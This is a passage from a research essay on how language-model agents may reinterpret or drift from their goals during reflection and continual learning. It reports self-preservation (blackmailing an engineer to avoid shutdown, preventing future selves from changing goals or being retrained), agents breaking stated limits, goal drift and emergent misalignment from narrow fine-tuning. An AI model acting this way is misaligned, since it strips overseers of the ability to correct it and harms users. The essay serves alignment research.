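Herd says that some of his examples may not survive careful inspection, but his argument needs only the claim that several goals would explain a model's behaviour in training equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 30% chance of settling on the intended reading of its goals and a 17.5% chance of settling on each of four others. The intended reading is the most likely, but the agent still ends up with a different one 70% of the time. This result depends heavily on the numbers. A model that understands what its developers meant may have a 99% chance of settling on their reading, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

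Training on long tasks should discourage an agent from swapping its goal, because training penalizes an agent that swaps halfway through and fails the task. But Herd points out that this pressure fades once the model rarely swaps goals in training. The model's resistance to swapping ends up about as strong as the training tasks required, which may not be enough if deployment gives it stronger reasons to think about its goals.

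### Finding, choosing and replacing a meaning

By reflecting on a goal, a model can discover what the goal meant all along, choose between meanings that training left open, or replace it with a different goal. Herd's examples include all three cases, which are not equally worrying.

Suppose the clinic's assistant asks why it has been guarding records. It works out that it guarded them for the sake of the people they describe, so it should protect both people in record 4471. The assistant has discovered something about its old goal. It still acts as it did before when a record describes one real person, which is the usual case.

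Suppose a patient asks the assistant to stop reminding her to take her heart medicine, and without reminders she will probably stop taking it. The goal "protect patients" could mean protecting her health or protecting her right to decide. Most patients want to be well, so the two readings may have led to the same action in nearly every case the model met in training. If so, the goal doesn't determine which reading to follow, and the assistant is choosing one even if it writes that it has worked out what protection really means.

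Suppose an assistant whose goal is to protect patients asks why they need protecting and answers that illness is bad. It adopts the goal of reducing illness, and when one patient catches something infectious, it sends his name and diagnosis to forty neighbours. The original goal clearly covered his privacy. The assistant has replaced that goal with another, though its reasoning may have looked like an attempt to understand the original one.

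We can tell a discovery, a choice and a replacement apart by looking at cases that the old goal had already settled. Only a replacement changes any of those answers. By this test, forcing people to be safe is a replacement, since developers train models to respect people's decisions. Helping insects may only be a choice, at least until it conflicts with helping humans. The test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody has a list of the cases its training settled. The agent's own explanation won't help much either, because it could say "I now see what protecting patients means" in all three situations.

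### Replacing many values with a simpler one

*Value systematization* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, describes one way a replacement could happen. An agent learns to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Ngo compares this to science, where general relativity turned Newton's mechanics into a special case. Just as a scientific theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data, an agent revising its values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping the values it has.

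His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, a value that explains many of those intuitions. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might reason the same way, conclude that honesty is only a means to welfare, and start lying whenever it is useful. They would then be overriding the intuition that lying is wrong, which is one of the intuitions utilitarianism was meant to explain.

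Ngo suggests that an AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over people, while one that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents. He also expects AIs to systematise their values less than humans do. People have a strong urge to systematise their morals but hardly any to systematise their taste in food, and large networks have less need than brains to save space by simplifying.

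For Ngo, a value is simple if the agent can state it easily in the concepts it already uses to predict the world, so a new ontology can change which values are simple. Before the audit, "keep every record safe" was a short rule. Now it needs exceptions for test entries and merged files, so "protect each person" is shorter, and in this case choosing the simpler rule gives the right answer. But if the assistant later described the whole clinic in terms of risk scores, the shortest rule might be to lower the total score, whatever happened to individual patients.

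Ngo was thinking mainly of changes during training, where the small steps of gradient descent help keep a model close to its existing goals. A single paragraph in the context can introduce a new top-level value, but that value competes at every step with the old habits in the weights.

The main objection in the comments on Ngo's post is that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no reason to switch to a simpler value W just because W would generate all three. It might use W as a shortcut for quick decisions, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Similarly, someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute would still want that after learning what the rest of the machine does. The commenter thinks people who drift towards their shortcuts have lost track of which values were the original ones, and that an ideal agent would not.

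Ngo replied that most values aren't as well defined as this. For example, it's unclear whether a gear that repairs itself until none of its original atoms are left is still the gear the person cared about. Someone with rules against lying and hurting people may not know what counts as a lie, or what to do when the rules conflict. Simpler values would resolve these questions, and Ngo expects capable minds to correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense. The commenter answered that some of these cases are discoveries. Someone who learns that their friend's bank account number is B, not A, will send the money to B but feel the same about the friend.

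The two largely agreed in the end. An agent has no reason to change a well-defined value that conflicts with nothing else and concerns something the agent understands correctly. De Blanc's utility functions can meet these conditions, but a language model's values are mostly too loosely defined, so the objection gives little reason to expect them to stay fixed. Another commenter asked why an agent should mind if its values conflict, when people constantly go with whichever feels stronger at the time. This question is harder to answer. A language model can do the same, and may need a general theory of its values only when someone asks it to justify a choice or when a long task requires many choices to be consistent.

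### Settling on a goal and keeping it

Reflection can end in reflective stability, the state of an agent that has examined its goals and wants to keep them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines any single property of an AI system as reflectively stable if the system would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself.

Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal from changing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that a goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent stops pursuing it. Herd expects this reason to take hold rather suddenly. Suppose an agent wants both to make paperclips and to collect stamps. Once it realises that the two goals compete for its time and that a later change of mind could end either project, it has a reason to rank them and to prevent its future self from changing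 the ranking.

If this happened to an agent with good values, clever arguments and long conversations would have less effect on it. The agent might even help its developers notice drift. But an agent that had settled on a bad reading of its goals would protect that reading from everyone, including the people trying to correct it. Even if the agent's values were good, developers who later found a small mistake in them might be unable to fix it. Lucassen and colleagues note that early theorists tried and failed to find a utility function that is reflectively stable, gives an agent some outside aim and leaves it indifferent to being shut down.

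Herd used to hope that agents would stabilise their goals when they first understood them, before they had thought hard enough to reinterpret them. He now thinks this is unlikely to happen by default, because an agent about to lock in its goals has good reason to check first that they are the right ones. He worries that this check could lead the agent to reinterpret them.

An agent with frozen weights has few ways to make a conclusion about its goals last. It can write the conclusion in its notes, where it will last only as long as the notes do. It can also write it in its standing instructions, if it has permission to edit them, or try to prevent its developers from retraining it.

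### Reasons to expect little change

People's goals survive most changes in their world model. Students who learn quantum mechanics still like the same music, just as they still have the concept of a chair. But some changes do affect goals, and people who lose their belief in God sometimes change how they live.

Herd doubts that the human record tells us much about language models. People have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that keep working while they reason, whereas he thinks a language model's values are closer to habits. Hoping that a nice model stays nice after reflection might be like hoping that a ten-year-old has the same values at twenty, or that a brilliant and very unusual child who grew up in a cult has the same values at twenty as at four. Herd says it is important to find out which comparison fits better.

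One reader of Herd's essay replied that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. People can ask themselves whether they want to be thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty. Developers have used an enormous amount of computing power to train models to follow instructions, so that tendency may be more like thirst than an opinion. The reader still thought a model might have learned the wrong version of instruction-following or might find creative ways to misread its instructions. Frozen weights strengthen the comparison with thirst, because nothing a model writes can weaken the trained tendency. But thirst has a definite object, while "follow instructions" leaves open whose instructions to follow and what to do when they conflict.

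A well-disposed model might also reason its way to good readings of its goal. If its concern for people affects which considerations come to mind and which arguments convince it, as Pope's account of values suggests, then the same concern will guide how it interprets the goal. Developers can encourage this by teaching models the reasons for their principles. A good reading seems the most likely outcome in the clinic, where almost any reasoning that starts from caring about patients leads to protecting both people in the merged record. The model's concern is less reassuring in the heart medicine case, where both readings come from caring about the patient.

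Finally, the conclusion disappears when the session ends, unless the agent stores it. This protects mainly against rare conclusions. If the weights lead an agent to the same interpretation of its goals whenever it thinks for long enough, thousands of separate sessions can reach that interpretation without memory. However, testers would have a good chance of seeing such a common conclusion before release if they let the model think for as long as its users will.

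### Early tests of reflection

Lucassen and colleagues ran some of the first experiments on this subject, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They describe an agent on a long task as having a stack of plans, from its highest goal down to its current step. When a plan fails, the agent has to go back up the stack and choose again. Ideally, it would reconsider its plans at any level where replanning with its current knowledge would change its next step. An agent that followed this rule perfectly would reconsider even its highest goals if that would change what it did. If it would reject those goals on reflection, getting better at long tasks would also make it more likely to abandon them.

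The researchers told the models to solve quadratic equations by factoring, but chose equations where factoring would not work and let the models switch to the quadratic formula. They interrupted at intervals to ask the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became much more likely to say yes shortly before it switched, as the ideal rule would predict. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

Lucassen and colleagues also asked the models to choose between cards in the strategy game Dominion and looked for preference cycles like the one that switching between characters can produce. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When shown one of its cycles and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 removed it every time under all six wordings of the question, but GPT-3.5 did not. They took this as a sign that more capable models are more willing to give up unstable preferences once they notice them,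 but called their results very preliminary. The experiment shows little about moral values, because cards can be ranked by how much they help a player win, and there is no comparable standard for ranking honesty against kindness.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

When Herd looked for further evidence in September 2025, he found no experiment on what happens when a model reasons about its goals. The closest one since is probably in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). Six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation). Each model could write a prompt for itself, test it in conversations with a copy of itself that used the prompt, and then adopt it or declare that no further change was needed. In some of the 54 runs the model had no assigned aim,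 in some it was told to make itself happier, and in the rest it was told to make itself better.

When a run stopped depended mostly on the model. Both Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs, Opus usually after one to three versions. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model was still claiming improvements at the end. In the happiness runs, Gemini kept inventing new characters for itself, each of which found fault with the last. For example, it replaced the Weaver with the Gardener, reasoning that a tapestry is dead and does not grow.

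The stated values were fairly steady. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version, and no model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, manipulation or power. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had mentioned. In one happiness run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It reasoned that values generate behaviour and that instructions for carrying them out are unnecessary. This resembles value systematization, and it removed the words about being helpful. The happiness aim also made most models stop mentioning the user. On average, 31% of the prompts in a happiness run named the user, compared with 99% when the aim was improvement.

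The models' behavior changed much less than what they wrote. Stroganov had models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement, and had a judge compare the answers blind. For GPT-4o, the judge could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. For GPT-5.1, it preferred the older prompt's answer eight times and the newer one's three times. This fits the view that habits in the weights persist whatever a model concludes about itself. But the questions were mostly ordinary ones, where very different readings of a goal would lead to the same answer.

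Agents also revised written values in Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen's (2026) coding study, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 short value statements and had it improve programs over 15 rounds. Agents told to prefer bold changes did better than agents with no stated values, and agents told to be conservative did worse. When agents could edit their own values, the bold agents lost some of their advantage and the conservative agents made up some of their deficit. The agents may have returned to the model's usual habits, or they may have adapted their values to the tasks. The performance scores fit either explanation, and the values concerned how to write programs rather than ethics.

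### Moral reasoning before acting

In other experiments, models reason about a moral choice instead of their goals. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two open models sometimes judged an action wrong and took it anyway. Thinking first about what was at stake moved their choices back towards their judgment. In Llama 3.1, it lowered the probability of the wrong choice by 0.35 compared with an equally long task unrelated to morality. In OLMo 3, the drop was only 0.08, but the model ran out of space before finishing its reasoning in 92% of cases. These results support the hopeful view that reflection brings out the values a model already has.

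The effect of reasoning looks small in recent frontier models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) compared five of them on 100 moral scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. The share of answers that the models assigned to each moral framework changed by at most five percentage points. The direction varied by model, and changes of that size could be due to chance.

A written principle doesn't easily override training, even when a model is told to reason from it. *Reflect* (2026) replaced the principle of harmlessness with "harmfulness" and tested the model on 500 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model's tone became more combative, but it still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. But when Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be evil, its ratings of harmful tasks reversed, so the result may depend on the model or on how forceful the prompt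 is.

Discussion between models seems to have more effect than reasoning alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that, for all six models tested, groups of identical models approved more readily of breaking a moral rule for the greater good after six rounds of discussion than a single model did. The paper's explanation is that some models became more impartial and others shifted in how willing they were to act at all. One might instead read the result as systematization, since utilitarianism is Ngo's standard example of a simplified value.

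None of these experiments tested a model in the situation Herd describes, where an agent asks what its goals mean in the middle of a long task and then acts on the answer. Herd proposes having a second model interrupt the first with leading questions, then measuring what the first model says and does. He tried a rough version by hand, in one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1 set in an imagined future. The model could follow all the lines of reasoning he was worried about, though it needed a lot of prodding to go far. With little prompting, it also came up with the idea of preventing its future self from changing how it interpreted its goals.

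## What happens when a model's own conclusions are trained into its weights?

Developers can make an agent's conclusion permanent by training the next version of the model on the text that records it. They then no longer need to process that text on every request. This is a form of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), training pipelines increasingly feed a model's own filtered outputs back into its weights.

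### Learning to answer without the context

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a context as it behaved with it. The old version acts as the teacher and sees the context c. The new version, the student, starts with the same weights and has to answer the same queries without c. Training looks for weights that minimise

average over queries q of KL( p_old(answer | c, q) ‖ p_new(answer | q) )

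KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare his corridors. It is zero only when both versions give every answer the same probability.

Suppose c is the clinic's audit report and q asks how many people record 4471 covers. With the report in its context, the old version gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "one" a probability of 0.1. The student, which doesn't see the report, starts with 0.1 for "two" and 0.9 for "one", so the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. When training has raised the student's probability for "two" to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. When that probability reaches 0.9, the divergence is zero, and the student answers q as if it had read the report.

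Training on a single query may teach the model only that one answer. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Doc-to-LoRA* that developers therefore usually have a model write many questions about the context. They think safety instructions are especially well suited to this kind of training, because the instructions otherwise have to stay in the context all the time.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes how Anthropic researchers used a prompt to make a language model act as an assistant, then trained that character into the weights. They ran a model with 52 billion weights on text that had the prompt in front of it and saved the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

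Developers can also distil reasoning. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a model solved problems step by step, and researchers then trained the same model to give the final answer directly. The trained model no longer writes out its steps, so a supervisor can't read how it reached the answer.

Two methods change where the training text comes from. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student generates its own answers, and training penalises tokens to which the teacher, given the context, assigns low probability. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) uses no generated answers. The teacher reads the earlier part of a new document and predicts the later part, and the student learns to make the same predictions without seeing the earlier part.

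### Training data that the model writes

A model can also write the material for its own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of statements that follow from the passage, and the system fine-tunes the model on it. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without the passage in its context. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edit that led to right answers.

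For example, after reading the audit, the clinic's assistant might write "The penicillin allergy in record 4471 belongs to only one of two people." Training the assistant on that sentence could help it answer questions that the audit doesn't directly address.

Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on passages from a reading-comprehension test. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly without the passage.

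| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own statements, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so what a model writes about a text matters more than the text itself. SEAL also learned to choose its own training settings for visual puzzles. On eight puzzles selected because the model could solve them with the right settings, 72.5% of its self-edits led to the right solution, compared with 20% before the outer loop.

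Updating the model on one passage after another gradually lowered its accuracy on earlier passages, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The outer loop also relies on questions whose answers people already know. For ordinary text, Zweiger and colleagues suggest letting the model write its own test questions while the passage is in view. But such a test would mainly measure whether the updated model's answers match its earlier reading of the passage, which could be wrong.

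### From a prompt straight to new weights

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and some newer methods calculate the weight change directly from the text. The rank-1 update that Dherin and colleagues derived is exact but differs for every query token. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one matrix M that comes as close as possible for a whole set of examples:

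minimise over M: Σᵢ ‖M aᵢ − W δᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ is the vector that attention passes on for token i without the prompt, and δᵢ is the change the prompt makes to it. The method also adds a fixed vector, which I leave out of the next example.

In the toy network used earlier, no single weight change could reproduce the context's effect on all three queries. The context turned (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1) and left (1, 1) unchanged. The best single matrix sent the three inputs to (⅔, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔) and (4/3, 4/3), so every coordinate was off by ⅓.

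The compromise can work well in real models. Mazzawi and colleagues removed an instruction from a small Gemma model's prompt and wrote its effect into the weights. The changed model added and multiplied numbers as accurately as the original did with the instruction. When asked to rewrite toxic comments politely, it left 6.2% of them toxic, compared with 6.7% for the original with the instruction. But it named the right capital city only 47.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the original. It also learned an invented dictionary of 32 entries with 91% accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers reworded the question. A clinic assistant changed in this way might correctly say that record 4471 covers two people and still delete the allergy note.

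Charakorn and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network. Theirs reads a document and, in less than a second, produces a LoRA adapter. This is a pair of small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + α B A

α sets the strength of the change. The researchers trained the hypernetwork on many documents with the context distillation objective, so that one pass through it has roughly the same effect as a whole training run. On one reading-comprehension test, a model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got when the passage was in its context.

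An agent that learns every day would collect many adapters. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters from hypernetworks point in similar directions even when they come from different documents, whereas ordinary fine-tuned adapters are nearly at right angles. Separate discoveries may therefore interfere more when a hypernetwork installs them. Yang and colleagues got better results by combining the hypernetwork's internal representations of the documents before it produced an adapter.

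In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a hypernetwork to help an agent retry failed tasks. After a failure, a supervisor, which can be the agent itself, writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The hypernetwork turns this advice into an adapter, and the agent tries again. With a small Qwen model, the method's success rate was 18.2% higher than Reflexion's on a simulated shopping site and 13.9% higher on household tasks. Reflexion keeps such advice in the context. Written advice often fails to change what an agent does, as Stroganov's self-written prompts also suggested, and the same conclusion may affect its behavior more once it is in the weights.

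Some models edit their weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports on an experiment in which a team led by Jiajun Fan gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its weights and its graded answers. The model found an internal direction that distinguished finished answers from ones that ran out of space, and weakened that direction. Its accuracy on 490 new maths problems rose by 6.6 points.

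SEAL had reference answers, Wen's agents had tasks that either succeeded or failed, and Fan's model had graded solutions. There is no comparable way to check a conclusion about what a goal means.

### Do the gradualist premises come back?

The premise about shared concepts returns in full, because updates again reach the concepts that the model's values use.

Training a model's conclusions into its weights also brings back small steps, at least when developers use gradient descent. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals and truthfulness, and that examples with large gradients do the most damage. Leaving those examples out preserved much more of the model's earlier behaviour, as a gradualist would expect. A hypernetwork, however, makes its whole change at once,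 with no step size to limit it.

The premise about feedback is weaker. Suppose that, after the audit, the clinic's assistant concludes that any record with two home addresses covers two people. This is true of record 4471, but record 2203 belongs to one woman who moved. When asked how many people her record covers, the old version, with the conclusion in its context, gives "two" a probability of 0.9.

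The student begins with the right answer, giving "one" a probability of 0.9, and its loss on this question is at its highest, 1.76. Training moves it towards "two" through small updates that each change the shared concept of a patient, and the loss reaches zero when the student is as wrong as its teacher. The new version might then split the woman's file and leave the penicillin warning in only one half, so a doctor who opens the other half won't see it.

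The loss trains the student to match the teacher's values, as far as they show in the teacher's answers. If the audit didn't unsettle the assistant and it still put people before records, distillation would teach the next version to do the same. That would be better than a note, which a later session might not retrieve. But if a day of reading an insurer's letters had made the assistant care less about patients' comfort, distillation would pass that on just as accurately.

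A reinterpreted goal is harder to judge. Suppose the patient asks the assistant to stop reminding her about her heart medicine, but it reasons that protecting her means protecting her health and keeps sending the reminders. If developers distil only its final decisions, the next version will ignore such requests without giving a reason, so a supervisor will have no argument to dispute and no note to erase.

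Gradient descent keeps values and beliefs connected, but it doesn't ensure that either is right. Developers could restore the missing feedback by scoring outcomes they care about, such as whether the woman in record 2203 keeps her allergy warning, though someone would first have to notice that her case matters.

### Training on statements about the model

Training a model on a conclusion can also affect behaviour that the conclusion isn't about. In an experiment described by Marks and colleagues, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, a Llama Nemotron model trained on documents about its own coding habits took up the habits they described.

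Training a model on an accurate description of its own mistakes could reinforce them. Suppose the clinic's assistant reviews its letters and writes, "The clinic's assistant treats each record as one patient." The sentence correctly describes its past mistakes, but training on it may teach the next version to keep making them.

Training text about AI in general can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI systems. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding AI-written documents in which AIs behaved badly, as about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, while adding documents in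 which AIs behaved well lowered it to 9%.

The good documents also helped in scenarios that none of them covered, where the rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. The bad documents made no difference there. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour, models trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary models. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, but the results suggest that what AI systems write about themselves will influence their successors if it enters the training text.

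The size of such effects depends on the model. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that training on claims of consciousness changed GPT-4.1's preferences but had smaller effects on two open models.

### Narrow training, broad changes

One form of spillover is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

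*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether other subjects have the same effect. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and answer them correctly, with obvious errors or with subtle ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and then gave it 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct sets did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

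The researchers then compared the models' activations before and after training, using a tool that breaks them into simpler features. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models. In pre-training text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. This fits the persona account, in which giving bad advice is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

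Training the clinic assistant's own conclusions into its weights is risky because its mistakes can look like subtly wrong health advice. In mixtures of good and bad answers, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, while insecure code had to make up 75% of its mixture. But the experimenters had asked for wrong answers, and an honest mistake with sincere reasoning attached might be much weaker evidence of a bad character. Marks and colleagues point out that insecure code stops causing broad misalignment when the user in the training examples asks for it.

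The format of the training data also seems to matter. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same stories did. Context distillation and self-generated training data often use questions and answers, so they may be especially prone to this kind of spillover.

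### What developers can check first

A major advantage of training over change inside a context is that developers can intervene before it takes effect. They can read the conclusions, discard the bad ones, test the new version and keep the old one in case the new one fails. Wang and colleagues also found that a feature linked to bad characters can serve as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

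That repair may be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python code.

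In another experiment, the bad data were recipes that contained poison only when they included fish. The model gave harmless answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The clinic's new assistant could likewise pass every test on ordinary records and fail only on merged ones, so testers would miss the problem unless they knew to test those.

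Reading the data doesn't catch everything either. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026), Owain Evans, a co-author of that study, described a model trained on 90 harmless facts about a person's life, such as their favourite composer. Together the facts matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him and express his politics. In other work by his team, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. In context distillation the teacher and student usually start identical, so a filter that looks only at the meaning of the text could miss a trait that passes between them.

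Evans expects good behaviour to generalise from narrow training too. But he points out that developers want one quite specific kind of good character and need it to be extremely reliable, whereas almost any kind of bad character is a problem.

Tests have to allow for chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and each round of training on its own outputs lowers that rate by half a percentage point. On 1,000 test questions, two runs of an unchanged model typically differ by about 0.6 points, so comparing the model with its previous version would probably show nothing unusual. After 20 rounds the rate would be 88%, and comparing the model with the original would clearly show the decline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends measuring this variation between runs first, and finds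 that asking more questions improves precision more than using a better judge.

These checks take time, and the fastest methods leave very little. Charakorn's hypernetwork turns a document into an adapter in under a second, and Wen's agents receive new weights between attempts. These adapters stay separate from the original weights, so deleting one removes its effect. Wen and colleagues also show that developers can merge adapters into the model, making a lasting change that helps with new tasks. Undoing the merge requires a saved copy of the earlier model.

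## What can keep values steady while the world model changes?

Saved copies and careful tests help to protect a model's values when developers retrain it. Gradualists can reply that earlier training already protects them in deployment. Developers now use reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a model reads documents, runs programs, finds out that an early assumption was wrong and carries on from there. A score at the end of the task then changes the weights. In the simplest version of the method, the update is

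θ ← θ + η · R · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(aₜ | cₜ)

During training, a high score for the whole task makes what the model wrote at each step more likely in that step's context, including what it wrote after its context had overturned a belief. Gradient descent has therefore already shaped how the model applies its values while its beliefs change, and freezing the weights preserves the result.

This reply works only if the training tasks resemble the changes the model meets later, and if the score depends on the model's values as well as on whether it finished the task.

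### Where the reply may fail

Safety training can fail to carry over to situations that differ from it in simple ways. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that nearly all the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for chatbots. But as agents in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes behaved terribly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. The researchers think that where safety training had left a gap, the models fell back on what pre-training had taught them about AI characters. When the researchers later added tool descriptions to the same chat requests and varied the instructions, the models' behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were no use for the requests.

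If a list of useless tools can change a model's behavior, a change of ontology could easily fall outside its training too, especially one nobody has experienced before.

The score can miss important differences between runs even when the training task is a good match. Suppose the clinic's assistant trains on cases like the audit, and R is 1 if every reminder reaches the right person. A run that keeps the allergy warning and a run that loses it both score 1, so the update strengthens both equally. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on 30 tasks, with and without stated limits, and measured both task success and broken limits. Depending on the model, agents solved between 12.2% and 81.1% of the tasks and broke the limits in an estimated 13.3% to 65.6% of the runs that had them.

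Training on task success may also encourage the behaviour gradualists hope it prevents, because it teaches agents to ask what their goals are for. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd suggests that developers could provoke reasoning about top-level goals during training and penalise bad conclusions. But this would produce a system that reasons well about everything except itself, which Herd compares to "a dike that's fated to burst."

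### Do agents keep a goal they were given?

If training over long tasks generalises well, an agent should at least keep to a goal in its prompt while its context fills up. Researchers test this with goal-drift evaluations. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The prompt set a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. Emails and news stories then pushed the agent towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent spends in line with its goal in an undisturbed run, minus the share it spends that way under pressure. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

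Over 30 trading quarters, four models told simply to maximise profits had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93. A prompt that called profit their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

A harder version told agents to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell the wrong ones. In general, agents were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones correctly. The clinic's assistant might likewise address its new letters to the right people but never correct the merged file.

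Forgetting the goal doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased, so the models seem to have been copying their own past behaviour. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. The goals they tested came from a prompt and may be less stable than values from training.

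On the original test, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 quarters in newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But many of these models inherited the drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In another experiment, the goal in the prompt changed after 15 quarters. Qwen3 kept pursuing the old goal, as did Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning, but Sonnet 4.5 with written reasoning switched. These results are a bad sign for an assistant whose context holds thirty letters based on a mistaken ontology.

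Trained values can also lead an agent to break its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. GPT-5 mini, told to put efficiency before security, broke that instruction in every run by the ninth task, but it hardly ever broke an instruction to put security first. By contrast, comments in favour of usefulness led Grok Code Fast 1 to give up privacy.

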